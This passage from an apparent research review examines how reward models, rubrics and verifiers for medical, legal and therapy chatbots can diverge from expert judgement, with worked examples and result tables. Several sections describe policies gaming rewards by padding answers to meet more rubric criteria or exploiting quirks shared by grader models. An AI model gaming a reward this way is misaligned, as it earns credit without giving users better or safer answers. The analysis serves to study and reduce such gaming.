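The paper says that all eight models improved on the faults HARVE did not target, but its results show that three got worse, by 0.4, 1.6 and 1.9 points. Seven of the eight improved overall on RM-Bench, a general test, though the researchers had considered its scores when choosing $\alpha$. GRM-Llama-3.2's accuracy on mathematics fell from 36.2% to 28.9%.

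A simpler correction for style would probably not have worked. Liu and colleagues estimated a "style" direction by comparing long and short answers, all of them sound, and it overlapped considerably with the fault directions. But removing the style direction alone lowered accuracy on the targeted faults by 0.8 points. Removing only the part of each fault direction that did not overlap with style raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and removing the whole fault direction raised it by 16.7.

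HARVE can only reweight information already present in the internal state. If the state is the same whether or not an answer mentions causation, no choice of weights will give the two versions different scores. The researchers also did not train a policy with an edited reward model, so it is unknown whether the policy would learn another fault that the edited model still rewards.

### Sharper criteria from excellent answers

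Rubrics have a different weakness in that they often give good answers the same score. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a first rubric from the question alone, then used it to score a pool of answers from strong models. GPT-4.1 compared the two highest-scoring answers and revised the rubric to separate them. The researchers repeated these steps with the revised rubric, using up to four pairs per question.

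In one example, a girl with recurrent pain at the inner corner of the eye develops chills and double vision. The top two answers both diagnose an infected clot in the veins behind the eyes, and each scores 18 out of 20. The revised rubric adds a criterion for recommending urgent imaging, which only the first answer does, and another for naming other nerves that the clot may affect. The first answer then scores 25 out of 27 and the second scores 22.

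The imaging criterion is a clinical improvement, but the marks look doubtful. The printed answers may be abridged, but neither names the other nerves, and the first still gets a point for doing so. Both get three points for linking the early symptoms to their cause, though only the second explains how the infection probably began in the tear duct. Without those four points, the first answer would score 21 and lose to the second.

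Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 medical questions and, separately, on 1,147 financial ones. GPT-4.1-mini was the verifier. The win rates in the table show how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The other columns give scores out of 100 on HealthBench and the financial part of PRBench.

| Rubric used in training | Medical win rate | HealthBench | Financial win rate | PRBench |
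|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% | 26.9 |
| Revised with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% | 26.9 |
| Revised with one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% | 28.4 |
| Revised with four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 33.5 | 48.9% | 29.6 |
| Revised with four pairs from 16 strong models | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% | 30.2 |

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged which answers won, so part of that gain may come from the policy learning GPT-4.1's preferences. The benchmark scores rose by about 5 points in medicine and 3 in finance. They are better evidence because professionals wrote the benchmarks' rubrics, although a model applied them. No doctors or financial experts judged the trained policies' answers.

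In longer training runs, policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then declined on both the win rate and the benchmark. Those trained on the most refined rubrics also declined, but much later. The rubrics also remained poor at separating good answers. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, they agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time before refinement and 47.9% after. The researchers counted ties as errors, so agreement below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics were worse than guessing.

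Refinement may do little to prevent dangerous mistakes. The researchers classified the changes to medical rubrics and found that the largest group (16.7%) required explicit statements or justifications. Only 6.6% introduced penalties or prohibitions, and 1.8% concerned risk or safety. Mahmoud and colleagues had found that about 90% of the weight in rubrics already went to what an answer should include. Two excellent answers seldom contain the mistakes a weaker policy makes, so comparing them gives the rubric writer little reason to forbid them.

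### Adding criteria as the policy changes

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, used the policy's own answers during training to find criteria missing from the rubric. At each step, they sampled eight answers from the current policy and eight from a comparison model, either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compared the answers in pairs and turned any important difference that the rubric did not cover into a new weighted criterion. After removing duplicates, they added about eight criteria per question to the reward for that step.

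One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards full marks for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about acids gets the same score, so the reward doesn't discourage padding. During training, o3-mini generated criteria against padding, such as avoiding needless detail and long lists.

The researchers support the idea with a bound. Let $g_U$ be the average change that training would make to the policy under a complete rubric, and $g_R$ the change it makes under the actual one. Then

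$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{missing}} |w_i|.$$

The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters $\theta$. The sum is the total weight of the missing criteria, so reducing it from 10 to 4 lowers the limit on the error by 60%. This assumes that the verifier grades correctly and that every added criterion belongs in the complete rubric. A new criterion that rewarded jargon would add to the error.

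They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. Experts wrote the problems and their rubrics, which averaged 18 criteria each. The rubric scores below come from 332 other problems, graded against the experts' original criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the comparisons behind the win rates. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

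| Criteria used in training | Rubric score | Win rate | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rubrics only | 39.2 | 51.8% | 36.2% |
| Plus a fixed list of general criteria | 39.7 | 53.3% | 36.6% |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 40.9 | 57.1% | 33.6% |
| Plus comparisons with the starting model | 41.4 | 61.0% | 37.6% |
| Plus comparisons with the previous policy | 41.5 | 56.5% | 38.1% |

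Most of the gain in rubric score came from having extra criteria for each question. Finding these criteria by comparing answers added only about half a point over finding them in single answers. Comparison had a clearer advantage on GPQA-Diamond, where comparing with the starting model and comparing with the previous policy both beat the single-answer method by at least 4 points. On win rate, comparing with the starting model did better than using single answers, but comparing with the previous policy did slightly worse.

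The instructions required o3-mini to base each new criterion on something in one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge, so the new criteria miss any omission that both answers share. They also give the verifier more chances to make mistakes. Rezaei and colleagues compared several possible verifiers with human graders, and on average the verifiers did worse on the expert problems than on general ones.

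Experts wrote the original rubrics but did not judge the trained policy's answers, and none of the problems were in medicine or law. In those fields, o3-mini would have to detect that one answer gave the wrong dose or omitted a legal exception.

### Rewarding a refusal when the source is missing

A legal assistant often works from passages found by a search system. If the search misses the relevant passage, the best reply may be to say that the retrieved text does not contain the answer. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, trained reward models to prefer such a reply.

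The researchers used 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, each with a passage that answers it. In half of the test conditions, they placed that passage among nine others. In the rest, they removed it along with related passages and supplied ten others. Four language models wrote 2,400 answers in all, and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled them.

The 1,220 response pairs in LegalRewardBench come from a set of ranking rules. When the text contained the answer, an attempt to answer ranked above a refusal. Two attempts were ranked first by their support in the text, then by correctness, then by completeness. When the text lacked the answer, a refusal ranked above any attempt, even a correct one. In 78% of the pairs, the choice is between answering and refusing. Correctness decides only 56 pairs, and completeness only 38.

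The first attempt at training on these pairs barely worked, and the researchers traced the problem to length. Their reward models are language models that can score an answer by the total log-probability of its tokens, and every extra token lowers the total. When the text lacked the answer, refusals averaged 12 tokens and attempts to answer averaged 104. If each token had a log-probability of −0.5, the refusal would score −6 and the attempt −52. The refusal would also score higher when the text did contain the answer, even though refusing would then be wrong.

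Franzone and colleagues scored LegalRewardBench by the average log-probability per token, which removes the automatic advantage of short answers. But DPO, which they used for training, compares total log-probabilities. They therefore had Ministral-8B rewrite the shorter answer in each pair of unequal length. The model expanded good refusals to two or three sentences that explained what was missing. Where the text contained the answer, it replaced the bad refusal with a confident answer from general knowledge.

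| Training pairs | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| General | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Legal | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| General and legal | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Legal, rewritten | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General, and legal rewritten | 81.4% | 84.9% |

The largest gain is 25.6 points, for Ministral-8B. But the researchers had rewritten the test pairs in the same way, so training on rewritten pairs also prepared a model for the test's style. Ministral-8B had also written the replacements, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma gained almost 20 points too.

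The rewriting also removed most bad refusals from the pairs, so a reward model could score well by favouring every refusal. A separate general test suggests that this did not happen. On that test, Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 78% when the text lacked the answer and from 74% to 93% when the text contained it, though each figure is based on only about 50 pairs.

The training carried over unevenly to American law. On 500 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, Ministral-8B improved from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training it had answered "yes" almost every time, but afterwards it distinguished the two answers fairly well. On 117 bar exam questions, its gain of 4.3 points was within the margin of error. Two larger Qwen models gained less than 3 points on either test.

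Omissions remained a problem. The researchers reviewed 40 of the trained model's mistakes on the general test and found that in 55% of them, the model had preferred a shorter answer to a more complete one.

No lawyers checked the labels. When the researchers repeated the labelling with three other models, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same preferred answer, but different models can make the same legal mistake. The researchers also tested only how the reward models judged pairs and did not use them to train a policy, so the effect on legal answers is still unknown.

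### Checking a clinical note against the consultation

Some documents are written from a source that contains most of what a correct text should include. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues trained a model to write medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients (*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, 2025). GPT-4o broke each conversation and each note into short factual claims.

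Recall is the share of the conversation's claims that the note supports, and precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports. The reward is

$$R = 10 \times \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a conversation contains 20 claims. A cautious note includes 15 of them and makes no errors, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.75 and its reward is 8.6. A fuller note includes 17 of them but also makes one false claim, that the patient has no allergies when she is allergic to penicillin. Its precision is 0.94, its recall is 0.85 and its reward is 8.9. The fuller note is more dangerous but gets the higher reward because every claim counts equally.

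Jhaveri and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on about 800 conversations, sampling three notes for each. They tested the model on the remaining 200 and on ACI-Bench, a separate collection.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, before training | 0.844 | 0.646 | 0.732 |
| Same collection, after training | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.782 |
| ACI-Bench, before training | 0.886 | 0.652 | 0.753 |
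| ACI-Bench, after training | 0.908 | 0.697 | 0.788 |

Training on a similar F1 reward had cut radiology reports to half their length, but here recall rose, probably because extra claims were more often right. With F1 around 0.75, an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of matching is above roughly 38%. About 85–90% of the claims in these notes had support, so adding more usually raised the score.

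The researchers also tried setting the reward to zero whenever F1 was below 0.6. If three notes have F1 scores of 0.58, 0.72 and 0.74, the first note's reward is normally 1 point below the group's average. With the cut-off it is 4.9 points below, so training discourages that note much more strongly. This version reached an F1 of 0.780 after two passes through the data, almost the same as the ordinary reward achieved after three. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the cut-off speeds up training, but they give no result for the ordinary reward after two passes.

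These scores come from the same GPT-4o procedure as the reward, and no clinicians compared the notes. GPT-5, as a separate judge, preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity and counted fewer invented statements in them. But it preferred the two models' notes about equally often for factuality.

The conversation is also an imperfect standard. If a patient misremembers a dose, a note that repeats the mistake earns full credit, and one that silently corrects it loses points.

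### Penalising length

Long answers give a policy more chances to satisfy a rubric. *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) introduced an OpenAI benchmark of the same name that corrects for this when scoring models. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the benchmark has 525 cases covering clinical advice, documentation and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three physicians worked on each rubric. The developers selected difficult cases from a pool of 15,079, and about a third involve physicians trying to make a model fail.

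The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the adjustment as

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - 0.0000294\,(\ell - 2000)$$

where $s$ is the rubric score before multiplying by 100 and $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters. On the usual scale of 100, every 500 characters beyond 2,000 cost about 1.5 points. In this form, the formula also gives shorter answers a small bonus.

The model KMed-31B, whose developers had not limited the length of its answers in training, averaged about 4,400 characters. It lost about 7 points for length and scored 43.1. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 3,100 characters, lost 3 points and scored 59.1.

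Whether a similar penalty would prevent padding during training depends on its size. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment with the strong verifier, medical answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and gained about 13 points of reward by meeting more criteria. HealthBench Professional's penalty rate would have deducted 10.9 points for the extra length, leaving a small net gain. The steeper rate that the KMed developers used for the hard questions in the original HealthBench would have deducted 29 points, resulting in a clear net loss.

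A stronger length penalty is also risky, because it applies equally to padding and to necessary qualifications. Deleting ", provided her kidney function is adequate" from advice about metformin removes 42 characters, which raises the score by 0.12 points at the lower rate, unless the rubric has a criterion about kidney function, in which case the policy loses far more than it gains. Even 0.12 points can matter in GRPO, which magnifies small differences when a group's answers otherwise score the same. HealthBench Professional has so few criteria per question that it would leave many qualifications unprotected if developers used it as a training reward.

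OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the benchmark as a way to measure progress, and the KMed developers applied the adjustment only to finished answers. Neither reports training a policy with the penalty in its reward.

### Which gaps these changes can close

A reward can differ from expert judgement because nobody recorded what matters, because it scores ordinary answers wrongly, or because training produces unusual answers that it overrates. Each change to the reward mainly addresses one or two of these problems.

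| Change | Unrecorded standards | Errors on ordinary answers | Unusual answers from training | Was a policy trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARVE | No | Yes, for known faults | Not tested | No |
| Refined rubrics | Partly | Partly, by breaking ties | Delayed the decline | Yes |
| Criteria added during training | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Rewarding grounding and refusal | No | Yes, for unsupported answers | Not tested | No |
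| Claim-based reward | No | Yes, for facts in the source | Not tested separately | Yes |
| Length penalty | No | Only for excess length | Only for padding, not tested | No |

Of these methods, only adding criteria during training responds to answers the policy did not give at the start. The others fix the reward in advance, so their success depends on how well their designers anticipate what the policy will do. But o3-mini's knowledge of the field limits how far its criteria can extend an expert's rubric. If that knowledge doesn't include the danger of a particular dose, o3-mini has no basis for writing a criterion against it, and a verifier with the same gap would not flag the omission.

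Some of the changes could work together. A length penalty is safer when the rubric protects essential qualifications, and criteria added during training could cover some of those qualifications. A claim-based reward could give an allergy more weight than a remark about the weather, which would correct the penicillin example. Someone would still have to decide which qualifications are essential and how much weight to give an allergy.

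## Trials of ways to use experts' time

Every remedy described so far still needs an expert to decide what a good answer contains, and experts are scarce. Researchers have asked them to revise machine-written rubrics, check an answer key, define good legal writing and rate therapy sessions. One group proposes learning from decisions clinicians already make at work, which would take almost none of their time.

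### Physicians revise machine-written rubrics

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, began with 103,575 questions that people had put to chatbots, each with a pair of answers. GPT-5.1 picked out the 7,034 medical ones, and three physicians chose the better answer to each by majority vote. GPT-5.1 was then given their choice and drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. One physician suggested changes, and a second checked the revised rubric. Any rubric they did not both accept went through another round. Three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round, and all had passed by the third.

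The work took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours at $24 an hour, or about 5.4 minutes and $2 per question. Even if they spent all that time reviewing rubrics and none choosing between answers, each review averaged only about two minutes. That is enough time to notice an odd criterion, but hardly enough to read two answers closely and look up a dose.

Lyu and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on different versions of the rubrics. LLMEval-Med is a separate medical benchmark.

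| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med, reasoning | LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Physicians' revisions | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| General principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| General principles, 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

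The score on HealthBench Hard rose from 5.2% to 22.9%, and the unrevised drafts account for 16 of the 17.7 points gained. Revision added the other 1.7 points, as well as 4.1 points on the whole of HealthBench and 6.9 on reasoning. The score on safety and ethics fell by 3.6 points, although Lyu and colleagues credit the physicians with making safety-critical behaviour more consistent.

The drafts already contained some expert judgement, because GPT-5.1 wrote them to fit the physicians' choices. How much those choices contributed is unclear, since no run used rubrics drafted from the original users' preferences. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the questions, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. The physicians agreed with the users 60% to 64% of the time.

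### Reusing the rubrics on new questions

To avoid paying for a review of every new question, Lyu and colleagues grouped similar criteria and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 general principles. Each principle applies to a level of urgency, a level of uncertainty, a type of user (professional or not) or one of 21 kinds of task. For example, if only an examination or test could settle the matter, the answer should state this, avoid a definite diagnosis or dose, and suggest a low-risk way to find out more.

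For a new question, GPT-5.1 selects the relevant categories, collects their matching principles (about 23 on average) and turns them into a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. On the original questions, these rubrics did about as well as those physicians had revised individually. Adding 16,872 new questions raised the HealthBench Hard score by another 2.8 points. In a separate test with a fixed amount of computation, training once or twice on many questions worked better than training many times on a few.

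This makes good use of the physicians' work, but the principles came from the revised rubrics, so the time needed to produce them includes the 632 hours. It is unknown whether principles condensed from the unrevised drafts would have done as well. The published examples are also more about conduct than medical facts. A principle can require caution about doses, but GPT-5.1 still needs the medical information to apply it, such as the fact that levothyroxine is dosed in micrograms.

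HealthBench may overstate the gains from this kind of training, because it also uses a model to check answers against a list of criteria. Lyu and colleagues chose their verifier, Qwen3-32B, for its 87.6% agreement with HealthBench's usual grader, GPT-4.1. If both models give undeserved credit for the same things, a policy that exploits one will also score well with the other. The drafting instructions also specified criteria in "positive, additive form", which risks the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

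Some evidence suggests that the gains go beyond the format. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a general test without medical rubrics, the score of the policy trained on the physicians' revisions rose from 15.0 to 39.7. But that test is also scored automatically, and a blind comparison by physicians, without a rubric, would be a better check on whether the medical answers had improved.

### Correcting an answer key

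Experts can also check the answers that a reward treats as correct. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a clinical score, such as the risk of stroke. Its developers had GPT-4 extract the relevant facts from the notes and used short programs to calculate the answers. *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 27.3% of the 1,047 test answers are wrong.

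In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the program double-counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Some questions had no valid answer, such as one that applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

Mistakes like these can do more harm in training than random ones. If the answer key contains a random number, the policy will rarely produce it, so GRPO usually has nothing to reinforce. But if a program always counts one item twice, the policy can learn to do the same. When the notes lack a necessary fact, a wrong key rewards a made-up number over an honest refusal.

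Ye and colleagues had AI agents recalculate each answer from scratch several times, and kept the result only if a large majority of the attempts agreed. This gave new labels for 887 test cases. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and 66 marked the question as unanswerable. These 286 labels make up the 27.3%.

Physicians recalculated only 50 test cases, with one physician per case. Their answers matched the new label in 37 cases and the original label in 10. These were the cases where the two labels differed most, so the original labels are far more accurate overall than they were in these 50. If the physicians were right, the new labels were wrong in 13 of the 50.

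The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 training cases, one with the original labels and one with the recalculated labels.

| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on recalculated labels |
|---|---|---|
| 887 cases, graded by the recalculated labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| 50 disputed cases, graded by physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% |

The first comparison is biased towards the second model, because the same procedure produced its training labels and the test labels. If the agents consistently misread a scoring rule, a model that learned their mistake would gain marks for it. Testing against the physicians' answers is fairer, but the gap there is only about seven cases. The published confidence intervals are less than two points either way, which is far too narrow for a sample of 50 patients. They seem to reflect only how accuracy varied between saved versions of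 each model.

The advantage shrank to about one point on a medical exam and two later revisions of MedCalc-Bench. Part of the larger gap may therefore come from learning the agents' conventions, though those revisions could also retain some of the original errors.

The physicians' 50 calculations gave Ye and colleagues a reason to trust the agents' labels over GPT-4's, and the agents then labelled all the training cases. This approach saves experts' time wherever a calculation can settle the question. It would be harder to apply to a question such as whether a warning is clear enough, because several attempts by the same model could agree on a poor answer.

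### Lawyers define quality

Legal experts supplied the three headings in *LexReward* (style, legal elements and chain of reasoning). They first listed requirements from their own knowledge, then compared models' answers with reference answers to find what the list had missed. The legal elements are the parties, facts, statutes and decision, and the criteria for reasoning are order, completeness, correctness and freedom from repetition. Cai and colleagues trained a separate reward model, called LexRM, for each heading, and also merged the three models into one.

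The researchers tested each reward by having it choose among answers. For style, the correct choice was a reference text over a model's version. For the other two headings, the reward chose among answers from five models, and the table gives the average score of its choices.

| Chosen by | Style | Elements | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, or the average of the five models | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
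| The rubric itself | 79.0 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen version), a general reward model | 78.5 | 68.0 | 50.2 |
| LexRM for that heading | 81.8 | 66.3 | 50.5 |
| Merged LexRM | 69.8 | 65.8 | 46.8 |

The general reward model did better than LexRM on legal elements and almost as well on reasoning. Its lead on elements came mainly from predicting prison sentences (49.8 against 44.7) and analysing cases (64.2 against 59.2), while LexRM was slightly better at choosing answers with the right statutes. LexRM needed much less training data, so the lawyers' criteria may have made up for having fewer comparisons.

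When Cai and colleagues used LexRM in GRPO, the score for legal elements rose from 60.6 to 66.7. With a reward that checked only the final answer, it reached 60.9. LexRM raised the reasoning score by only 0.4 points. The experiments did not include a policy trained with the general reward model, so they do not show that the lawyers' criteria caused the improvement. The scores came from answer keys and automatic evaluators, not from lawyers.

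The style criteria are the hardest to defend as a measure of quality. The underlying reward compares an answer with 1,000 Chinese court judgments on five features: legal terms, subjective words, conjunctions, sentence length and common word sequences. It divides each difference by a typical value, averages the five results and changes the sign, so only a perfect match gets the top score of 0.

Sentences in the judgments average 64.7 characters, with a standard deviation of 45.3. Suppose a model advises a tenant in plain sentences that average 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 20. The difference is

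$$\sqrt{(64.7-30)^2 + (45.3-20)^2} = 42.9.$$

Dividing by the typical value of 26.1 gives 1.65, so the short sentences alone lower the answer's score by 0.33 points. A model that drafts judgments should sensibly aim to resemble a court judgment, but a tenant would probably find the shorter sentences easier to follow. LexRM's accuracy of 82% shows only that it recognises the reference style.

### Leaving out what clinicians cannot agree on

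Experts' ratings can also show which parts of quality are too uncertain to reward. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy. They used an established scale on which supervisors rate therapists from 0 to 6 on 11 skills. Two CBT practitioners rated 116 simulated conversations, but only 23 were rated by both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the scores during training, with penalties for four kinds of unsafe behaviour.

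The researchers dropped two skills from the reward because the practitioners agreed too little on them. The table compares these with two retained skills that had some of the weakest agreement.

| Skill | Alpha | Rank correlation | In the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided discovery | 0.23 | 0.54 | No |
| Application of CBT techniques | 0.35 | 0.35 | No |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.37 | 0.42 | Yes |
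| Understanding | 0.44 | 0.43 | Yes |

Twenty-three conversations are too few to apply the cut-off of 0.35 with confidence, since the margin of error for guided discovery's alpha is 0.45 in either direction. The choice of statistic also matters. Huang and colleagues mainly wanted scores that ranked conversations correctly, and guided discovery had a higher rank correlation than both of the retained skills in the table.

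There is a good argument for leaving a skill out of the reward when experts disagree about it. If they cannot agree which of two conversations shows more of the skill, nobody can check whether the judge model is right, and training may only teach the policy the judge model's quirks. But if guided discovery, which means helping patients reach their own conclusions, is left out, the chatbot might simply tell patients what to think.

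In this experiment, both skills omitted from the reward still improved. On a scale from 0 to 1, guided discovery rose from 0.11 to 0.75 and the use of CBT techniques from 0.07 to 0.63. These skills probably overlap with rewarded ones, such as focusing on the patient's key thoughts. However, the scores came from the same judge that supplied the reward, and the practitioners disagreed too much to provide a reliable standard for checking them.

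Omission had a very different effect on safety. With the penalties in place, the average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 0.38 to 0.13, according to the judge. Without them, it rose to 0.43, and the chatbot failed to address a crisis in 70% of conversations instead of 10%, even though its therapy skills still improved greatly. Leaving something out of the reward is therefore much riskier when a policy can improve at everything else without it.

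In this experiment, unlike most of the training experiments described earlier, clinicians rated conversations from both before and after training. The two practitioners, who did not know which model they were rating, gave average scores across the nine rewarded skills of 0.15 before training and 0.57 after. The judge's averages were 0.16 and 0.59, so its scores and the experts' rose by similar amounts. The practitioners had also co-written the study, but an outside clinician who rated ten conversations from each model found a similar improvement, from 0.19 to 0.69. All the patients were simulated, so it is not yet known whether real patients would benefit.

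### Learning from clinicians who overrule software

When software recommends a drug and a doctor chooses something else, the two options can serve as a preference pair without the doctor filling in a rating form. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose training reward models on these overrides. They estimate that 50 clinicians managing chronic diseases could produce at least 500,000 recorded decisions in six months.

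Overrides are difficult to interpret because they can have many causes. The clinician may know something that is not in the record, disagree on medical grounds, lack time, have to follow a local rule, or lack the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation. For example, a newly qualified nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on the recommended drug might refer someone with heart failure to a cardiologist instead. The referral provides little evidence about whether the drug is right for the patient.

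Singh and colleagues therefore give each clinician a competence score $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine. The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative $a'$ to the recommendation $r$ is

$$\sigma\big((\beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa)\,(R(a') - R(r))\big)$$

where $R$ is the value of each action for that patient and setting. The constants $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, which have nothing to do with the KL penalty, control how much competence matters. The training loss also multiplies each decision by $\beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa$. When the two actions start with equal scores, a clinician's influence is therefore proportional to the square of that sum.

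Suppose the drug is the right choice, but 35 of 50 clinicians each have a competence of 0.2 and refer the patient. The other 15 each have a competence of 0.9 and prescribe the drug.

| Constants | Influence of the 35 who refer | Influence of the 15 who prescribe | Model prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence ignored | 35 | 15 | Referral |
| $\beta_0 = 0.5$, $\beta_1 = 1$ | 35 × 0.7² = 17 | 15 × 1.4² = 29 | Drug |
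| $\beta_0 = 2$, $\beta_1 = 1$ | 35 × 2.2² = 169 | 15 × 2.9² = 126 | Referral |

Modelling competence can rescue the right recommendation, but only if the constants give it enough weight, and the proposal does not fix their values.

Clinicians' competence is hard to measure. One method scores clinicians by how well the current reward model predicts their choices, retrains the model with more weight on those who scored well, and repeats. A specialist who is right when most colleagues are wrong could therefore get a low score, and her choices would get less weight in the next reward model.

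Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and would reject any reward model whose preferred actions were associated with worse patient outcomes. But doctors refer sicker patients more often, so referral may look harmful even when it helps. Separating the effect of referral from the effect of being sicker requires careful causal analysis. They also warn that competent clinicians may share a bias, which the weighting would amplify. Once the software stops recommending something, nobody can accept or overrule it, so the model's error may never be detected.

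The proposal grew out of work with a system in use, but Singh and colleagues report no trained reward model and say validation is under way. It is still unclear whether competence can be separated from preference in real override records.

### Combining experts who disagree

Averaging or voting is the simplest way to combine experts' judgements, and works well when their disagreements are mistakes. *ClinAlign* reports 55.2% unanimity, the rate expected if each physician independently picked the right answer about 82% of the time. A majority vote of three would then be right 91% of the time, halving the error rate.

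Groups of three would also be unanimous 55% of the time if 82% of physicians belonged to one school of thought, 18% belonged to another, and the two schools always preferred different answers. The vote would then give the majority school's answer 91% of the time, and the other school's answer whenever two of its members happened to be in the same group. It would not remove any mistakes. Researchers cannot distinguish mistakes from differences between schools using agreement rates alone. They would need to follow individual physicians across many questions to see whether the same people kept disagreeing in the same way.

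Adjudication, which means examining a dispute until someone resolves it, saves time by concentrating on disputed cases. It suits factual questions better than questions of values, and it can hide disagreement. When the physicians in *ClinAlign* chose between answers, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.47, yet pairs of them accepted every rubric within three rounds. Agreeing on criteria may be easier, but some reviewers may also have given in, and their objections are not recorded in the final rubric.

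Training a separate reward model for each school of thought would preserve their differences, in line with Jafari and colleagues' recommendation. LexRM's results support this indirectly, since merging its three models lowered the style score by 12 points and the reasoning score by nearly four. But those models represented different aspects of quality rather than rival schools, and none of the trials here trained separate models for experts with competing views.

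Separate models also need more data, because each school would need several representatives. Someone must then decide which model to use. A clinic could choose the one that matches its policy on disclaimers, but a public chatbot has no such policy. Its developer could require answers to score acceptably with every model, but this might make them longer and more cautious than any of the experts would want.

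## Expert review of trained and deployed systems

Most training experiments so far have used other models to evaluate whether the policy improved. A blind review by experts tests this more directly. The experts compare answers from before and after training without knowing which is which, and their preferences show whether the higher reward came with better answers.

Such reviews can agree or disagree with model judges. In a study of general writing, *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), human raters mostly ranked models in the same order as a model judge did, except that they marked down a policy trained with the reward model GRM-llama-3B for being too wordy. In two larger health care studies, clinicians preferred the trained model, but by less than the model judges' scores suggested.

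### Consultations with simulated patients

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to carry out online medical consultations. The model questions a simulated patient, then submits possible diagnoses, a management plan and clinical notes. Some patients withhold important facts. For example, one woman's lips are swollen because she takes lisinopril, but she says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill" unless the model asks for its name.

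Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each consultation with the correct diagnosis and the full case in front of it. The main part of the reward is

$$R = 3\left(\tfrac{3}{9}m + \tfrac{2}{9}d + \tfrac{1}{9}(h + c + n + s)\right)$$

where $m$ is management, $d$ diagnosis, $h$ history-taking, $c$ communication, $n$ the notes and $s$ conversational style, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Penalties then reduce the total. Inventing clinical information costs 2 points, a contraindicated action costs 3, and running past 30 turns costs up to 1. An otherwise perfect consultation therefore drops from 3 points to 1 if the model invents a symptom, and to 0 if it recommends a dangerous drug. In the earlier bicarbonate rubric, by contrast, a tenfold overdose cost only a fifth of the marks.

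For the blind review, a panel of board-certified physicians compared the trained and original models on 100 cases designed by clinicians. Both models ran inside the same clinical software, which its developers had tuned for the original model. The researchers excluded three cases because of problems with the simulated patient.

| Dimension | Preferred the trained model | Average preference (−2 to +2) |
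|---|---|---|
| Completeness of information gathering | 90.7% | +1.42 |
| Overall impression | 87.6% | +1.21 |
| Appropriateness of the management plan | 75.3% | +0.93 |
| Diagnostic assessment | 66.0% | +0.89 |
| Naturalness | 47.4% | +0.56 |
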